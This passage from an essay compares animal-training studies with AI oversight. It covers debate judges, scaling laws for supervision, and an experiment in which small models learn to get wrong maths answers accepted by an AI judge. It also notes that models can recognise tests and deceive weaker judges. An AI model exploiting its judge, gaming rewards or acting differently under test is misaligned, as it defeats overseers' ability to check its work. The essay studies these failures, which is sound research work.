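| Left the room | 16 | 72% | Catala and colleagues |
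| Looked the same way as the knower, but without a view of the food | 16 | 62% | Catala and colleagues |
| Turned her back | 20 | 58% (not significant) | Johnston and colleagues |

Dogs in these studies showed no significant preference when both people had seen the food hidden, or when neither had. They did prefer the knower when only she had seen it, but only modestly. They chose her 62% of the time. Ignoring the difference would have found the food half the time and always following her would have found it every time, so the dogs got about a quarter of the available benefit. In the test where both people looked the same way, 13 of the 16 dogs followed the knower on the first trial, but over 24 trials only three dogs individually did clearly better than chance.

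That test hasn't held up well. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) describes a repeat with more dogs, in which both people kept their eyes fixed on the wall. The dogs no longer followed the knower more often than chance, although they did when the guesser turned her back. Huber, who worked on the original study, now thinks the knower in that study may sometimes have tracked the hiding with her head and eyes. The 2017 paper says she looked straight to the side, but even a slight movement would have made her look more attentive.

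The simplest explanation is that dogs trust people who seem to be paying attention. Catala and colleagues accept that pet dogs could have learned this at home, where people looking at food are better guides to it than people who aren't. *#caninecog* suggests that dogs may have a "theory of attention" but not a theory of mind (an understanding of what others know). *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* is also evidence against a theory of mind, since dogs that could learn for themselves whether a new barrier blocked the view didn't use that experience to infer what someone else could see. *Gaze following* lists capuchin monkeys, horses and pigs among the other animals that have passed some version of the task.

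Other cues can override attention. Johnston and colleagues tested another 20 dogs with people who each marked a container with a coloured wooden block instead of pointing. These dogs followed the knower only 36% of the time, significantly less than chance. The researchers think the guesser attracted the dogs by turning back round just before they chose.

Young children had the opposite difficulty in experiments by Palmquist and colleagues. Four-year-olds chose the cup indicated by the adult who had seen the sticker when both adults marked their cups with an object, but chose at random when the adults pointed. The children seemed to stop using what they knew about who had seen the sticker when someone addressed them directly. Adult judges of an AI debate may have a similar weakness if both models address them confidently and persuasively.

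### Judging the source or judging the argument

A dog in the guesser-knower task can't check what either person tells it, so it can only use signs of who had access to the information. In most AI debates, both debaters are copies of the same model and have seen the same problem. Those signs therefore can't help the judge, who has to check the arguments to decide which is right.

Access also shows only that an informant could know the answer. The knower in these experiments always pointed to the food, so dogs never had to consider whether she might lie. If she had wanted to mislead them, their preference for her would have led them away from the food. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to know in advance which side is honest, but must be able to settle some point in the dispute.

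Johnston's dogs chose correctly 86% of the time when they could watch the food going under the cup, even though the guesser pointed to the wrong one, compared with 58% when they had to rely on the two people. The gpt-oss judge could have checked the critic's objections against the problem in front of it, but usually treated them as testimony. It was then relying on informants, as the dogs did when a screen blocked their view, but it had no clue about which informant had seen more.

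If two models disagree about whether a program works, and one has run it while the other has only read it, the first has better access to the answer. Its statement that it ran the program isn't enough, since that could be false, but a log that the model can't edit would show which model ran the program. The supervisor could then check the disputed result by running the program again.

The 2026 experiments used mathematics, programming, puzzles and statements of fact, all with known answers. But a debate about whether a long research plan is wise might never reach a point the judge can settle.

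## What happens as the gap in ability widens

In the debate experiments, the judge was usually only somewhat weaker than the models it judged. Kenton and colleagues warn that a gap between people and a superhuman AI could lead to different kinds of failure, partly because their judge and debaters had similar designs and training.

Supervision seems to get harder as the gap grows. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, students barely outperformed the weakest teachers. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. But the gap wasn't the only factor. A 7-billion student with a 3-billion teacher improved more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion teacher, although both students were roughly twice as large as their teachers.

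### Turning a gap into a probability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between a supervisor and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They had language models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is *D* points above the supervisor's, the supervisor's chance of winning is

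1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

With *D* = 400, this is 1/(1 + 10), so the supervisor wins about one game in 11, or 9%.

These ratings apply to a single game. Engels and colleagues predicted them from general ability, which they measured using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that a model below some level of general ability can't play the game at all. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line with its general ability until it plays so well that more ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two superintelligent players would always draw.

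A 400-point gap in general ability can be much more or less than 400 points in a particular game, depending on how steeply the rating for each role rises with general ability. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds before a judge that hadn't seen the source text. More able models were better at judging but no better at misleading a judge, probably because extra skill helped both debaters. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. More able models did better in both roles, but the villagers' rating rose faster than the Mafia player's.

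Engels and colleagues find this pattern promising, and it is if supervisors improve along with agents, but people won't improve nearly as fast. If a supervisor's ability stays the same, only the agent's rating matters, and that rating stayed flat in debate but rose in Mafia.

One way to improve supervision is to build a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose one extra point of general ability adds one point to the game rating in either role, and a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the supervisor wins half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. But if the supervisor has no advantage over an equally able opponent, adding the intermediate model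 lowers the chance of success from 9% to about 6%.

Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 13.5% in Mafia when the gap in general ability is 400 points. A judge could get half of the debates right by guessing, so the debate result is hardly better than the Mafia result.

The models they tested covered a range of only 274 points, so both estimates depend on the lines continuing straight beyond the data. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it better. The chain calculation treats each check as independent, but similar models could all miss the same trick. These are good reasons not to use the percentages as forecasts. The analysis is more useful for deciding what to measure, since it shows why a supervisor needs to know which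 side gains more from extra ability on a given task.

### When a better judge matters more than a bigger lead

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the gap in ability determines how quickly a model learns to exploit its judge. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a fixed AI judge marked their answers correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. In one case, a model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

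Wang measured how much a model had fooled its judge by calculating the percentage drop in the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers. For example, if a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at the start and 86% later, its rejection rate has fallen from 73% to 14%, a drop of about 81%.

Most of the judges were larger than the models they judged, so the gap that varied was mainly the supervisor's lead over the agent. In scalable oversight, the ability gap is how far the agent is ahead. If the difference in ability determines how quickly a judge fails, a judge with a bigger lead should last longer. Wang planned two comparisons to test this.

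| Comparison | Model's parameters | Judge's parameters | Judge's size relative to the model | Training steps until the judge had lost half its ability to reject wrong answers | Loss in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, bigger lead | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 times | 26 | 82% |
| First, smaller lead | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 times | 90 | 41% |
| Second, bigger lead | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 19 | 98% |
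| Second, smaller lead | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 times | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the judge with the bigger lead was less accurate and was fooled faster, 3.5 times as fast in the first and nearly twice as fast in the second. Across Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge, the models tended to fool more accurate judges less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). Size was a poor guide to how deeply a judge would be fooled. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their ability to reject the smaller model's wrong answers.

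The gap may still matter. A more accurate judge also has a bigger lead over any given model, and with only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the gap. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved about as many problems as that model did, so the study provides little evidence about judges much less capable than the model. When Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge that was already less capable than their model, the model exploited it faster. Either accuracy or the gap could explain this, because weakening the judge also widened the gap.

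Wang's result is still useful to someone choosing a judge, because a developer can measure a judge's accuracy on problems with known answers before training begins, even if nobody knows how able the model will become. But good accuracy at the start isn't enough, since even the most accurate judge lost over a third of its ability to reject wrong answers. Approval was also a bad guide to progress. One judge's approval of a model's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of those answers that were right fell from 33% to 25%.

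### Ants supervising humans

The judges in these studies could understand the question. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a gap so wide that the supervisor has no concept for much of what the agent could do. Nobody can give an example of an option humans couldn't conceive of, so Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans always obey, and seven short memoirs each describe a different arrangement.

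| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never learn about disease, and colonies die in an epidemic |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| Familiar tasks, with free time to study the world | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
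| Provide information only | They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection |
| Only things the ants could recognize | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth |
| Whatever a council thinks the ants would want if they understood | They put ants on spaceships near the speed of light, though the council is divided |

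The anteater farm is reward hacking, as Kelly the dolphin's hoarding was. But once the staff drained the pool and saw Kelly's hoard, they knew what was wrong with rewarding her for each piece of litter, whereas the ants couldn't understand an anteater farm even if someone explained it to them. The ants also can't forbid the farm while allowing the antifungal, because they couldn't name either one, and any rule strict enough to stop one would stop the other too.

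Conitzer doesn't think this makes current alignment research pointless. He suggests that many researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one far ahead of people only in some respects, and he finds that more realistic than an AI that turns out to be only slightly ahead of them. The trained animals in the earlier sections fit that description fairly well. APOPO's trainers can't smell tuberculosis, but they know what it is and why they want the rats to find it. Animal training therefore offers almost no evidence about a supervisor that lacks the relevant concept.

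### Are humans a special case?

Unlike ants, people can ask about a concept they lack. Grace (2023) argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could clean the inside of pipes in return for sugar, or leave a house in return for honey, if someone could propose it to them. AI systems can talk to us, so she thinks the comparison between us and ants fails. She answers the objection that a superintelligent AI would have concepts we lack by arguing that a useful deal needs very few of them.

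This is a good argument about trade, where both sides can see whether they got what they wanted. That is why honeyguides and honey hunters can cooperate using only a few signals. But judging someone's work takes more understanding than agreeing to a trade. An ant that understood an offer of honey still couldn't tell whether an antifungal was safe.

Language may also have given humans an advantage that other animals lack. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that smarter species don't generally control less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them. Human dominance could therefore come from crossing a threshold. Several commenters thought the threshold was the ability to pass on and accumulate knowledge, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones worked out. Most people can learn arithmetic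 with Arabic numerals, but few could have invented them.

If that is right, people may already be on the same side of the threshold as any future AI. Even if they couldn't come up with its ideas, they might still be able to learn them, given a clear explanation and enough time. Tools, written records, and institutions that divide a problem among thousands of specialists would help. The physicists who wrongly marked down GPT-6 Astra worked out that the mistakes were their own, and no ant could do anything comparable.

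But a more able AI would have language, tools and records too, and could make better use of some of them. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. Even if people could eventually understand everything an AI proposed, they might not have time. If it made one difficult proposal a day and a team needed a month to understand each one, the team could check about one in 30. Checking a random sample might discourage frequent cheating, but it would probably miss a single disastrous proposal.

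Conitzer also doubts that everything important is within human reach. His example is quantum physics, which people still have little intuitive understanding of after a century. But physicists can test its predictions very precisely, so the example also shows that people can check an idea they don't fully grasp.

The ant comparison therefore seems too pessimistic about work whose results people can test safely. It is more worrying where a test would come too late, or where people wouldn't know what to test for. It is an open question whether there is a further threshold beyond which people could no longer follow even a patient explanation. Studies of other animals can't answer it, because humans are the only species known to have crossed the first threshold.

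### How AI differs from any animal

A supervisor of AI has some advantages that no animal trainer has ever had, and some problems that no trainer has had to face.

**Copying a model makes it easier to test but also multiplies its mistakes.** No two rats are identical, so a result from one may not apply to another. A developer can test one copy of a model and learn a good deal about the rest, or ask two fresh copies the same question in different ways. But 1,000 copies can share the same hidden flaw, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 1,000 independent experts.

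**Rerunning a task helps the supervisor find out what caused a result.** Researchers can restart a model from a saved point, with no memory of the previous attempt, and change one thing. Pfungst couldn't do this with Hans to test the effect of where a bystander stood. *ReplayRCA* (2026) used replays to study why AI agents fail and how much damage a supervisor could prevent by stepping in. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, tied for first among five supervisors. But all the failures came from the three weaker agents, so the study doesn't show whether a small supervisor would catch a strong agent's mistakes. Replays are also less useful when the original task involved people or events that nobody can reset.

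**Retraining can help or hurt, depending on what the supervisor rewards.** The Siberian fox breeders had to wait for each new generation, and animal trainers have to work with inherited drives, such as a pig's urge to root. Developers can change a model's behaviour much faster and more thoroughly, but the model can also adapt quickly to a bad judge. In the quickest of Wang's four planned cases, the judge had lost half its ability to reject wrong answers by the time the model had produced only about 1,200 answers in training.

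**Looking inside the agent has helped, but only partly so far.** *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself, and four grandmasters were able to learn them. This is some of the best evidence that people can acquire concepts from a system far more capable than they are. However, four of the world's strongest players are not typical supervisors, and chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

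Other chess research is less encouraging. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The parts that contribute most to a model's skill may be the hardest for people to read.

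**Training on human writing mostly makes a language model easier to instruct and harder to check.** The model can understand detailed requests that a chimpanzee could not, and it has learned many human concepts, so it is less foreign to us than we are to ants, at least at first. But it has also read about the mistakes people make when judging evidence, so unlike a drongo, it may start with a good idea of what will persuade its judge.

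**Supervision is harder when the supervised mind can recognize tests.** Some of APOPO's rats worked properly only on the plot where finding mines earned food, and models can already detect far subtler signs of a test. A supervisor can respond by using real work as the test, but then a failure may do real harm.

**Rapid improvement does the most harm when supervision stays the same.** Evidence about a pouched rat's sense of smell will probably still hold in ten years, but a thorough study of one AI model may be out of date within months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could narrow this gap by providing better monitoring tools, but it could also widen the gap. Companies may also decide to save time or money by not using the tools they have.

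Wang's study is a small example of both effects. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper, while Wang designed each stage and checked the results. This let one person study 12 combinations of models and judges in detail, but that person also had to check all of the AI's work.
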